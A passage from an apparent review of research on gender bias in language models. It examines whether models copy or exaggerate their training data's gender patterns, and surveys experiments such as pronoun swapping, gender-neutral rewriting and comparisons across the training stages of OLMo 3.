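Part of the base model's apparent exaggeration could come from how the researchers counted. In Dolma, they counted gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. In the model's output, they classified whole responses and kept only those whose gendered words all belonged to one gender.

Discarding responses that mention both men and women can understate the minority gender's share. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses about plumbers, 800 about men and 200 about women, the same split as in its training text. Half of the responses in each group also mention a second person, who is male 80% of the time. Discarding the mixed responses removes 80 about men that also mention a woman and 80 about women that also mention a man. That leaves 720 about men and 120 about women, so women's share falls from 20% to 14%.

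The sentence counts in Dolma have a different problem, because the gendered word may refer to someone other than the worker. "The plumber told her the boiler was fine" counts as a female mention of a plumber. Suppose 70% of the gendered words near "plumber" refer to the plumber, who is a woman 5% of the time, and 30% refer to customers, half of whom are women. The count would then put women at 18.5% of plumbers. A model that correctly made 5% of its plumbers women would appear to have cut their share by 13.5 points.

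These numbers are invented, but either problem could plausibly explain much of the base model's 8.5-point drop. They are much less likely to explain the rise in Instruct, where a large male majority in engineering became a large female one.

Response length also matters, since a longer response has more chances to mention a second person. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found that a bias score for GPT-2 changed with the number of tokens generated, but did not consistently rise or fall as the number increased.

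The corpus and the prompts can also differ in what they describe. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) studied this with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The paper compared images of 62 occupations in the model's training data with images the model generated from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images.

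But many training captions mentioned gender, while the prompts did not. As with "male nurse" in the news, captions mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected. They mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images.

Across all occupations, the apparent amplification was 12.6 percentage points. It fell to 8.7 when Seshadri and colleagues left out captions that mentioned gender, and to 4.4 when they also chose the captions most similar to the prompts. When they used training captions as prompts, it was minimal. That last test may understate amplification, because a model may reproduce images especially well from captions it was trained on. Still, most of the original 12.6 points came from differences between the training captions and the prompts.

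Nobody seems to have made an equally close comparison for OLMo and Dolma. Researchers could take Dolma passages about plumbers, cut each one just before the first pronoun for the plumber, and record the probabilities OLMo gives to "he" and "she". If "he" comes next in 80% of the passages and OLMo gives it an average probability of 80%, the model is copying. This test would avoid both counting problems. Ideally, it would also use similar passages that were kept out of training.

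### How sampling can exaggerate an accurate model

Even a model with accurate probabilities can produce exaggerated text, depending on how software turns those probabilities into words. The simplest method, sampling, picks each word at random according to its probability. Developers often adjust the probabilities first to make the text more predictable.

One adjustment is temperature, *T*. If a model gives "he" a probability of *p* and "she" a probability of *q*, the adjusted odds are

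(*p* / *q*)^(1/*T*)

If a model's odds of using "he" for a plumber are 4 to 1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and "he" appears 80% of the time. At 0.7 the odds rise to about 7.2 to 1, or 88%, and at 0.5 they rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. At zero the model always picks the most probable word, so it uses "he" for every plumber.

Another adjustment, top-p, keeps only the most probable words, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen limit. If "she" has a probability of 0.9 after "the nurse said that" and the limit is 0.9, "she" reaches the limit alone, so "he" can never appear. A third adjustment, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most probable words. If that number is 40, it rarely affects "he" and "she", because both are usually in the top 40.

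Sampling cannot explain the OLMo result, because Thaler and colleagues reported amplification under all four settings they tried, including a temperature of 1 with no cut-offs. In the base model, sampling settings and types of prompt together explained only 2.2% of the variation in women's share. That doesn't prove the settings hardly matter, because occupations differ so much that even a shift of several points would explain little of the total variation.

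Sampling matters more for diffusion language models, a newer kind that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, tested one called LLaDA on stories about 60 occupations. LLaDA gave a 66% probability that a manager in a story would be a woman, but when it wrote stories with its usual settings, only 21% of the managers were women.

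One way the software exaggerates gender patterns is through its choice of which words to keep. At each step it draws a word for every blank, then keeps the words with the highest probabilities and discards the rest. When it draws the less likely pronoun, it is more likely to discard it. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier pronoun by about 2.3, enough to lower the other pronoun's chance from 40% to 22%.

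This alone would have made more of the managers women, since a woman was the more likely option. Something else must have caused the reversal, probably the order in which the software fills the blanks. It starts with the words the model is most confident about, and these tended to make a male character more likely before any pronoun appeared. The effect grew when the software filled more blanks at once to save time. In stories where the model started out roughly balanced, men were 55% of the main characters when the software filled one word per step and 80% when it filled four.

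Che and colleagues corrected both problems by choosing the pronoun first, with the intended probability, and then having the software generate the rest of the story around it. When they aimed for an even split, the result was within 1.4 points. So in LLaDA, much of what looks like a stereotype learned from text comes from a few lines of code that run after training.

ChatGPT-style models normally write one word after another, so this problem doesn't affect them. Che and colleagues also tested one such model, Qwen2.5 7B. Always picking the most probable word raised the share of female characters from 78.6% to 81.7%. This overall change is small, but the average could hide larger shifts in opposite directions for different jobs.

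### Exaggerated compared with what?

Suppose women make up 20% of the people in a job in the training corpus, 35% in labour statistics and 30% in a model's output. The model has reduced the imbalance in the corpus, but it still underrepresents women by 5 points compared with the workforce and by 20 points compared with an even split.

Thaler and colleagues found that, for most occupations, women's share in Dolma was below their share in US labour statistics. A model that copied Dolma perfectly would therefore underrepresent women in those occupations relative to the workforce, without exaggerating the gender patterns in its training text.

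The formula matters as well as the yardstick. Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification as the change in distance from an even split:

|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is women's percentage in the output and *T* their percentage in the training data. For architecture and engineering, Dolma has 19% women and Instruct about 70%. The distance falls from 31 points to 20, so by this formula the model reduced the bias by 11 points. By Thaler and colleagues' formula, women's share rose by 51 points, which they call amplification. Seshadri and colleagues would have left the case out altogether, because they excluded occupations in which the majority changed from one gender to the other.

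Thaler and colleagues' terms add to the confusion. They define a rise in women's share as amplification of bias, even when it brings a male-dominated job closer to balance, but they also describe the base model's fall in women's share as amplification. Reporting women's share in the text and in the output would be clearer than labelling the change.

Only a comparison with the training text can show whether a model copies or exaggerates its gender patterns. Comparing the model's output with labour statistics shows whether it matches a particular country's workforce, which is useful for factual questions but less obviously right for fiction. An even split between men and women is an ethical standard, and a reasonable one for invented characters if no job should have a default gender. As used in these studies, it also assumes only two genders, so a model that never wrote about a nonbinary person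 could get a perfect score.

### Sentences without gendered associations

If models only copied associations between words and genders, they should have little preference between "he" and "she" in a sentence whose other words have no such associations. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues tested this with 28 models, including Llama 2, Mistral and the first OLMo, in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* (2024). They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". For this pair, 22 of the 28 models preferred "he".

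To find suitable words, they counted how often each word appeared near "he" and "she" in the Pile, and compared the two using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Urchs and colleagues also used for *taz*:

δ(*w*) = PMI(*w*, "she") − PMI(*w*, "he")

A score of zero means the word leans towards neither pronoun. ChatGPT wrote sentences using words from a list of 500 with scores close to zero, and the researchers removed any sentence that contained a strongly gendered word. They filtered WinoBias and Winogender, two existing sets of sentences about occupations, in the same way.

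Belem and colleagues counted a model as neutral on a pair of sentences if it made neither more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. In the unfiltered sets, models were typically neutral on between 9% and 41% of the pairs. Removing sentences with gendered words hardly changed the results for the ChatGPT sentences. The researchers conclude that the bias may not be a simple effect of pretraining data.

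The word score can't support that conclusion alone, because it cancels out how common each pronoun is overall. Written out, it is

δ(*w*) = log [ P(*w*, "she") / P(*w*, "he") ] − log [ P("she") / P("he") ]

Suppose "he" is 2.5 times as common as "she" in a corpus, roughly the ratio Devinney and colleagues found in English news. A word with a score of zero then appears near "he" 2.5 times as often as near "she". A model that copied this ratio exactly would prefer "he" by 2.5 to 1 and fail the neutrality test.

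Weak associations can also add up. Three words in a sentence that each make "she" 1.5 times as likely together make it about 3.4 times as likely, if their effects are independent. Each word would pass the filter, but an accurate model would still give "she" a higher probability than "he".

The direction of the preferences is harder to explain by copying. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model preferred "she" minus the percentage in which it preferred "he", after filtering.

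| Model | Short ChatGPT sentences | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | +58 | −72 | −57 |
| OLMo 7B | +48 | −72 | −67 |
| Pythia 12B | +21 | −55 | −46 |
| Llama 2 70B | −27 | −65 | −42 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 | −63 | −54 |

All the models preferred "he" in sentences about occupations, which fits both the overall frequency of "he" and the association of most jobs with men in Dolma. In the ChatGPT sentences, some models strongly preferred "she" and others "he". If "he" is more common in all their corpora, its frequency can't explain a strong preference for "she".

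Small differences in training also seem to matter. A version of Pythia 12B trained on the Pile with duplicate documents removed scored +49 on the short sentences, more than double the ordinary version's score. Belem and colleagues looked for patterns in the sentences that might explain the preferences and found none. A single model's pronoun preference may therefore be weak evidence about its corpus, at least in sentences with few clues.

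### Speech translation

Speech translation provides a different test, because the speaker's voice can supply information that the words leave out. The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation must use "diventata" for a woman or "diventato" for a man.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied two designs of speech translation system, Transformer and Conformer, named after the parts that process the sound. Both had learned only from a public collection of translated speech, so the researchers could count how often each masculine and feminine form appeared in it. They tested translations into Spanish, French and Italian, with 309 to 453 gendered words per language and design.

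When the Transformer chose a feminine form in Spanish, that form was the rarer of the two in the training text 87.8% of the time (173 of 197 cases). So the systems didn't just use the more common form of each word, but they may still have been copying in a broader sense. If women's voices came with feminine forms in training, a system that uses feminine forms for women is reproducing that pattern.

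The researchers therefore replaced the sound input with zeros, which left only the part of the system that writes the translation. On average, masculine forms made up 68% to 71% of these words' uses in the Transformer's training text. Without sound, their share was 74% to 81% in the Transformer but only 63% to 64% in the Conformer, less than in the Conformer's training text. The two systems were trained on the same collection but moved in opposite directions, so learning from imbalanced text doesn't always make a model exaggerate the imbalance. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) also found that different kinds of language model responded differently to biases that researchers had added on purpose.

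Both comparisons have weaknesses. The systems were presumably never given zeros in place of sound during training, so their behaviour in this test may be unusual. The counts include every use of a word, and "diventato" can describe a problem as well as a man, so its frequency is only a rough guide to how often male speakers use it about themselves.

With the sound restored, the Transformer often overrode its preference for masculine forms. For example, the masculine "diventato" ("become") made up 57% of the uses in the training text, and the system gave it a probability of 85% without sound. With sound, when the speaker was a woman, it gave the feminine "diventata" 99%. It relied especially on how speakers pronounced "I" and similar words. But it was still right less often for feminine forms (77% to 81%) than for masculine ones (91% to 94%), so the preference for masculine forms probably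 still affected the translations.

Conti and colleagues don't recommend guessing gender from a voice, because some people's voices don't match what others expect of their gender. The study shows that a model can learn both a general default and a way to override it.

### Walking past a cosmetics store

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether something that merely appears in a scene can change the gender a model infers. The researchers gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. The sentences covered 124 places, jobs, sports and other things that people associate with one gender. The researchers compared each sentence with a neutral one, such as "Someone was walking down the street". The models were small versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which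 was among the leading models of 2026.

Things associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, even though the person had nothing to do with them. Across all 124 things, the shift towards the stereotyped gender was 73% as large as when the person was involved with the thing, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store".

Asking for a gender invites a guess, so the researchers also measured the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word, without asking anything. The shift is

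ln [ P(she) / P(he) ] after the test sentence − ln [ P(she) / P(he) ] after the neutral one

The sign is reversed for things associated with men, so a positive number always means a shift towards the stereotype. In the four base models, the average shift was 0.66 when the thing was only in the scene and 0.81 when the person was involved with it. A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped pronoun.

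Chen and colleagues connect this to a more general pattern, which they call semantic leakage. If a prompt says that Henry likes koalas and then asks for Michael's favourite food, models tend to give an answer related to koalas. In four of the nine models, this happened more often when the prompt was about two people than when it was about one.

This result is evidence against the idea that models learn only facts about people, such as who shops where. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models copy patterns in their training text, because the study did not examine any of that text. Novels and blogs that mention cosmetics stores may contain more women than those that mention hardware stores, whoever is doing the shopping. If so, a model would predict the next word more accurately by slightly favouring "she" after either kind of mention of a cosmetics store.

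Researchers could check this in Dolma by finding passages where someone of unstated gender passes a shop, then recording the next pronoun used for them. If the ratio of "she" to "he" were nearly twice as high after cosmetics stores as after other shops, the leak would already be in the text. If the kind of shop made no difference, OLMo would have to be combining associations from other passages. In that case, balancing the genders in sentences about who shops for cosmetics would not remove the effect, and only retraining on altered text could show which passages cause it.

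## Does changing the training text change the model?

A match between a corpus and a model's output doesn't show which text, if any, caused the model's behaviour. This problem remains even when researchers track a model as it learns. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues trained a small language model three times on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, saving copies during training. The model associated "nurse" with women earlier than it did "receptionist", although both associations ended up strong. This might be because "nurse" appeared 783 times in the text and "receptionist" only 66 times. But "nurse" was also more closely associated with feminine words in the text, and word counts can't show which of these differences mattered.

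One way to separate the two explanations is to add several hundred sentences about receptionists to the training text, keep the proportion of feminine words the same, and see whether the association appears sooner. Comparing models trained on two existing corpora, such as a news archive and a collection of forum posts, is a weaker test because the corpora differ in topic, length, date and style, and any of these could explain a difference between the models.

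### Changing "he" to "she" late in training

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) retrained models on the same text in the same order, changing only the pronouns. They had saved 154 copies of each model at different points in its training and recorded which text came between them, so they could go back to a late copy, change the pronouns in the text that came next, and finish the training again.

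"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 21 billion of 300 billion training tokens (7%). It tested this on models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion model, it also tried a longer version that covered the last 63 billion tokens (21%). Changing only the end of the training saves a lot of computing time. Training the largest of these models from scratch takes 33,500 hours of processor time, while repeating the last 7% takes about 2,300.

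Biderman and colleagues write that they changed most of the pronouns. EleutherAI, which released the models, says it replaced all the masculine pronouns in the training text for one of them, and recommends that model only for studying the effects of pronouns.

The researchers gave the original and retrained models three tests, and plotted the scores without listing exact figures.

| Test | Task | Effect of the new pronouns |
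|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | Choose "him" or "her" to replace a job title in a sentence | Fewer stereotyped choices at every size. The largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites |
| CrowS-Pairs (gender) | Compare a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped version | Less preference for the stereotype at every size, especially in the larger models, which started out more biased |
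| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | Little change |

This is good evidence that pronouns in pretraining text affect which gender a model associates with a job, since nothing else in the text differed. But the WinoBias score can make a model look fairer than it is. The score is the share of stereotyped answers, such as "her" for a librarian, and 0.5 counts as unbiased. Suppose the stereotyped answer is "him" for 50 questions and "her" for another 50, and a model gives 35 stereotyped answers in each group, for a score of 0.7. If it then switched to answering "her" every time, it would give no stereotyped answers in the first group and 50 in the second, and its score would fall to 0.5.

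Such a shift is plausible because the edited text had few or no masculine pronouns left. The shift can't explain why the largest model's score fell below 0.5, although a small dip could be due to chance. The same edit also might not have worked near the start of training, since later text might have undone it.

The edit didn't change most of what a text conveys about gender. It left names, words such as "father" and "king", and statements such as "boys don't cry" as they were. A prince would still rescue a princess, though both would be called "she". Because the replacement went in only one direction, it could strengthen some associations. In the hundred sentences about nurses, the ten that use "he" would change to "she" like the other ninety, making every nurse a woman. The edit also didn't add "they" or "xe" for nonbinary people.

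### Tracing a bias to particular documents

Editing every pronoun can't show which documents a model learned a particular association from. Researchers could find out by removing one document at a time and retraining, but a corpus of a million documents would require training a million models. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues developed a way to estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining the model each time. They used word vectors trained on New York Times articles and on Wikipedia, and one of the biases they measured was the association of science with men and the arts with women.

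Their method relies on a convenient feature of GloVe, the program they used to make the vectors. GloVe learns from a table of how often each pair of words appears close together. The table for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, so the researchers could remove a document simply by subtracting its counts. They then estimated each word's new vector from its old one:

*w*(new) ≈ *w*(old) − *H*⁻¹*g*

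Here *g* is the slope of the training loss at the old vector after the document's counts are removed, and *H* is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes as the vector moves. If a vector were a single number, with a slope of 0.02 and a curvature of 0.5, it would fall by 0.04. The document's estimated effect is the difference in bias between the new vectors and the old ones. Brunet and colleagues checked their estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining the vectors, and the results were close to their predictions.

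This shortcut is much harder to use with a large language model, which uses the same parameters for every word and doesn't learn from a table of counts. Biderman and colleagues suggest that Pythia's training records could help with such estimates, but they didn't test this.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure that retrains a model on only part of its training text. To apply it to nurses, a researcher would first collect test sentences in which a saved copy of the model is more likely to use "she" than "he" for a nurse. The researcher would then search the text the model learned from just before that copy was saved for documents that might be responsible, such as those containing both "nurse" and "she". After editing those documents, the researcher would go back to the previous saved copy, retrain it on the edited text, and compare the retrained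 model with the original on the same sentences.

Changing a word or two in each training document tests a precise idea but may have no visible effect on the model. Deleting whole documents is more likely to have an effect, but it also changes which topics the corpus covers.

Nadkarni and colleagues tested the procedure on factual knowledge, such as which city is the capital of France. They concluded that existing ways of finding the relevant documents don't fully explain why a model answers correctly. Finding the documents behind a gender norm would probably be harder, because a model could learn to expect female nurses partly from text that never mentions a nurse. The researchers cite the Pythia pronoun experiment as an earlier example of editing training text, but nobody seems to have published a test of the full procedure on gender.

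### Wikipedia, toxic comments and partisan news

These experiments don't compare one kind of source with another. Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora*, made an early attempt with BERT, which Google had trained on 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 800 million words of self-published books. They trained copies of it further on ten datasets, 20 times for each. They then measured how closely the vectors for 320 words, mostly jobs, lined up with *g*, the direction that separates feminine words from masculine ones:

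(1/*N*) Σ |cos(*w*, *g*)|

The formula averages over *N* words and ignores whether each one leans towards women or men. A score of zero means that none of them leans either way.

| Further training on | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Wikipedia and books only) | – | 0.051 |
| Questions about Wikipedia paragraphs | 104,744 | 0.052 |
| Toxic comments | 3,377 | 0.063 |
| Passages of fiction with ambiguous pronouns | 636 | 0.075 |
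| Sentences from books and articles on linguistics | 8,551 | 0.096 |
| Online replies to women and men | 10,000 | 0.127 |

Toxic comments raised the score less than sentences from works on linguistics did. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues read the comments and found that most of the abuse concerned race or sexuality rather than gender. The score wouldn't detect a model that had become more hostile to gay people.

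The scores may also reveal little about the text itself, because the copies learned to sort examples into categories instead of predicting words. With the 636 passages of fiction, BERT did hardly better than guessing (52%), yet its bias score rose by almost half. Further training of almost any kind seems to move the vectors. The online replies produced the highest score, but that task was to guess the gender of the person receiving the reply, which would strengthen any information about gender in the vectors. The original BERT had already learned from both Wikipedia and books, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

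In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further trained copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, with separate collections of news and Reddit posts for each leaning. This design separates the type of source from its political leaning, which the WinoQueer comparison of news with tweets could not do.

Most of the results concern politics in general. The models responded to statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz, and their responses mostly shifted towards the side the training text took. A few of the statements are about gender or sexuality, including one on adoption by same-sex couples, but the quiz combines them with many others into a single score for social views.

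Feng and colleagues' test of hate speech detection is more relevant. Copies of RoBERTa trained on left-leaning text were generally better at detecting hate speech against groups such as LGBTQ+ people and Black people, while copies trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against men and white people. The political slant of training text can therefore affect how well a moderation tool protects LGBTQ+ people, even after developers train the model to detect hate speech. Feng and colleagues did not test which pronouns or occupations the models assigned to people.

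### Rewriting text in gender-neutral language

If training text causes gender bias, then changing the text should help reduce it. Marion Bartl and Susan Leavy of University College Dublin tested this with gender-neutral wording, such as "firefighter" for "fireman" and "they" for "he" or "she".

Bartl and Leavy, in *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, trained word vectors from scratch on 250 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia, once with the original text and once after software had made it gender-neutral. Rewriting the text weakened the association of men's names with careers and women's names with family by 17%, of men and women with stereotyped jobs by 22%, and of men with science and women with the arts by only 5%.

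Some of these changes are probably noise, because associations unrelated to gender also changed. The association of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones fell by 7%, and another unrelated association rose by 9%. On a second measure, which divides each gap by how much the words vary, stereotypes about science and mathematics were stronger after the rewriting.

The new vectors captured similarity in meaning almost as well as the old ones, scoring at most 0.01 lower. But a simple classifier could still use the new vectors to sort words by their original gender association with 96% accuracy, down from 98%. The software had replaced "he" and "she" throughout the text, so a model can evidently learn a lot about gender from the other words.

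In *From Showgirls to Performers* (2024), Bartl and Leavy tried a similar approach with language models. They searched 200 million tokens of web text for unnecessarily gendered words and compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral terms. "Spokesman" appeared 44,004 times in that text and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times. They then trained three existing models further on about 500,000 tokens of rewritten text. The table compares the original models with versions trained on three passes through the text in which both nouns and pronouns had been made neutral.

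| Model | Prefers the stereotyped sentence (ideal: 50%) | Hurtful completions about women and men | Hurtful completions about LGBTQ+ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.9% → 54.2% | 14.0% → 12.4% | 14.6% → 12.6% |
| Phi-1.5 | 55.7% → 51.9% | 7.9% → 9.3% | 14.2% → 12.9% |
| RoBERTa | 60.2% → 49.0% | 3.5% → 2.8% | 5.0% → 4.1% |

The first test has only 262 pairs of sentences, so GPT-2's improvement amounts to seven pairs and RoBERTa's to 29. Most of the other changes are small, and Phi-1.5 produced more hurtful completions about women and men than before. On another test, based on Reddit sentences, Phi-1.5's bias against LGBTQ+ people was slight at first but became statistically significant in three of the four versions that Bartl and Leavy trained.

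They don't report a comparison with models trained further on the original text, so some of the improvement could come from extra training on news, web pages and Wikipedia. They also didn't test whether the models lost any general ability.

### A small dose of stories about women

Researchers can also try to offset a bias with text that leans the other way. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues tested this in Spanish, English and Valencian, the form of Catalan spoken around Valencia (*Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, 2024). They had GPT-4o write stories only about men and stories only about women. They then further trained three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 sentences from one set or an equal mixture of both.

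The researchers then had the models continue openings such as "A story in a hair salon tells that" and counted references to men and women. The table gives the number of male references for each female one, averaged across the published results for the three models.

| Further training on | Spanish | Valencian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Stories about men | 4.1 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
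| An equal mixture | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Stories about women | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The balanced stories brought the models only part of the way to balance, while the stories about women brought them close to it. This makes sense if the new text adds to what a model has already learned instead of replacing it. The result would then depend on how much the model is trained on the new text. Derner and colleagues used fewer than 20 training steps and chose their settings by trial and error. A longer run on the stories about women might have made men the minority.

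To check that the models hadn't begun to repeat the training stories, Derner and colleagues measured how much the generated texts differed from one another. In Spanish, this diversity score fell from about 0.76 to 0.71 after training on stories about women, and in English it hardly changed. Much longer training reduced the score to between 0.5 and 0.6. They did not report tests of knowledge or reasoning, so other abilities could have suffered too.

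The training changed representation, but the researchers didn't measure association. They also counted masculine plurals for mixed groups as male in Spanish and Valencian, which accounts for part of the imbalance in those languages.

### Training small models from scratch

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) reduced the processor time needed to train from scratch by using a model designed to learn from only 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. Training the model takes around 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

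Training was cheap enough for the researchers to include control runs. For example, adding a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence made the corpus 59% larger, so they also trained a model on a corpus with the same number of added sentences, all duplicates of randomly chosen ones. They published the results mostly as graphs.

| Change to the corpus | Measured bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
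| Add gender-swapped copies of sentences | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, but close to normal in the end |
| Add random duplicates (control) | Slightly lower | About the same loss as with swapped copies |
| Delete toxic and hateful sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
| Delete as many other sentences (control) | Smaller effect than deleting toxic ones | Slightly worse |
| Have Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
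| Change people's gender or race at random | Lower than with swapped copies | Slightly better |

The controls make these results more convincing than most of the earlier ones. Random duplicates harmed the model's ability about as much as gender-swapped copies did but reduced bias much less, so most of the improvement must come from swapping the genders. Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the gender-swap experiment from four random starting points and got similar results each time.

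The experiments with toxic text are less informative about gender because the bias score averages two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which also cover stereotypes about race and religion. Deleting toxic sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, could have lowered the score without changing much about how the model treats women. The result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' finding that some 4chan text made toxicity easier to correct, because Trhlik and colleagues did not try to steer the model afterwards.

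Rewriting toxic sentences with Llama 3.3 worked less well than deleting them, perhaps because the model introduced some of its own biases. This is weak evidence that machine rewriting could spread one model's tendencies through a corpus.

Of these methods, only changing people's gender at random added many nonbinary people. The software made someone nonbinary in 28% of the passages, a woman in 27% and a man in 24%. That is far more nonbinary people than any ordinary corpus contains, so the model trained on this text would be a good one to test for whether it uses "they" correctly or treats nonbinary people as people, but the published scores don't cover either.

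It isn't clear how well such results apply to current models. Trhlik and colleagues found that several ways of reducing bias had similar effects on their small model and on BERT, but BERT is old and small compared with current models. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, then checking those methods on larger ones.

### Varying the share of books, news and forums

Nobody seems to have trained matched models that differ only in their share of books, news and forum posts, then compared their gender norms. Longpre and colleagues came fairly close in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), where they removed whole categories of text, including books, before training. But they mainly tested how well the models answered questions.

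A fair test would need sources from the same years and the same total amount of text for each model. Researchers could train one model on equal parts of books, news and forum posts, then three others that each take half their text from one source and a quarter from each of the other two.

This would require 12 models, three for each mixture. If each were the size of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, it would take about 7,100 hours of processor time to train, or 85,000 hours in total. If they were as small as the one Trhlik and colleagues used, all 12 would take about 360 hours, which many university laboratories could manage. Models that small can't write stories good enough to analyse, but researchers could still use them to find out whether forum posts, novels or news articles do most to make a model prefer "she" for a nurse.

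## Does post-training remove what pretraining put in?

Retraining a model on altered text is expensive, so developers usually try to correct its behaviour in post-training. Many people assume that this weakens the stereotypes the model learned from books, news and forums. Checking that assumption directly requires copies of a model from each stage of its training, which few developers publish.

### One model at four stages

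The Allen Institute for AI, which released OLMo 3 in 2025, published copies of the model from different stages of training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compared four copies of the 7-billion-parameter version. The first was the base model. Each later copy had one more stage of training, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally on tasks that software can mark automatically.

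Each copy wrote short life stories about people in 15 occupations. In half of the 19,200 stories, the prompt said whether the person was a man or a woman, and in the rest the model had to choose. A second language model judged the character's gender from names, pronouns and other cues. Where the prompt had stated a gender, this judgement matched it 90.5% of the time.

When the choice was left to the model, post-training made women more common. The researchers report the change in odds, meaning the number of female characters for each male one. If women's share is *p* and the odds rise by a factor of *r*, the new share is

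*rp* / (1 − *p* + *rp*)

The last two columns of the table use this formula to show what the odds mean for two imaginary jobs.

| Copy of OLMo 3 | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model (95% interval) | Job that starts at 50% women | Job that starts at 20% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| After example answers | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) | 70% | 37% |
| After preferences | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) | 73% | 41% |
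| After automatically marked tasks | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) | 76% | 44% |

The intervals for the three later copies overlap widely, so the steady rise across them is less certain than the overall rise. The first and largest step could also be due to a difference in prompts. The base model's prompt began "I am thinking of someone who is a carpenter" and ended with the start of a story, while the later copies got an instruction to write a story. The later copies all had the same prompt, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 between the first and last of them.

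The sampling temperature mattered about as much as the example answers. By the study's estimate, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 multiplies the odds of a female character by about 2.6. A low temperature favours the likelier option, so this effect would be expected if the models already leaned towards women in most jobs.

### More women, in the same order

A model can write about more women and keep its stereotypes. Compared with the odds for an artist, the odds that a character was a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. Suppose the base model makes half of its artists women. The study's estimates then give these shares:

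| Women's share | Base model | Final copy |
|---|---|---|
| Artists | 50% | 76% |
| Secretaries | 89% | 96% |
| Carpenters | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Women's share rises in all three jobs, but nearly every carpenter is still a man and nearly every secretary a woman. The calculation assumes that post-training multiplies the odds equally in every job, so it can't prove that the jobs stayed in the same order. Gadhia and colleagues found better evidence in the stories themselves, where the most male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have female characters. In the other jobs, women's share of characters exceeded their share of the US workforce.

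*More Women, Same Stereotypes* describes the same combination in ten assistants of the GPT-4o generation. Each wrote 75 stories about each of 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. The study ranked the occupations by their share of male characters and compared this ranking with one from US labour statistics and another from people's ratings of how masculine each job seemed.

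The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is the share of job pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, tau was 0.72 with people's ratings and 0.62 with the labour statistics, so the model's ranking agreed with them on about 86% and 81% of pairs. All ten models were closer to the ratings, although the gap was small for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54). The ratings come from a 2003 study, so they may not match current opinion. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) had also found that the choices of four earlier models matched people's perceptions of jobs better than they matched official statistics.

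This lean towards women doesn't extend to every kind of character, since similar assistants left female animals almost entirely out of children's stories.

### Stories about women vary less

Gadhia and colleagues also compared stories whose prompts stated the person's gender. To measure how much the ten stories from each prompt differed in content, they turned each story into a vector and averaged the distances between all pairs. In the base model, stories about women were more varied than stories about men by 0.23 standard deviations. After post-training, stories about men were more varied by 0.44 to 0.50 standard deviations. Post-training had made stories about men much more varied and had little effect on the variety of stories about women.

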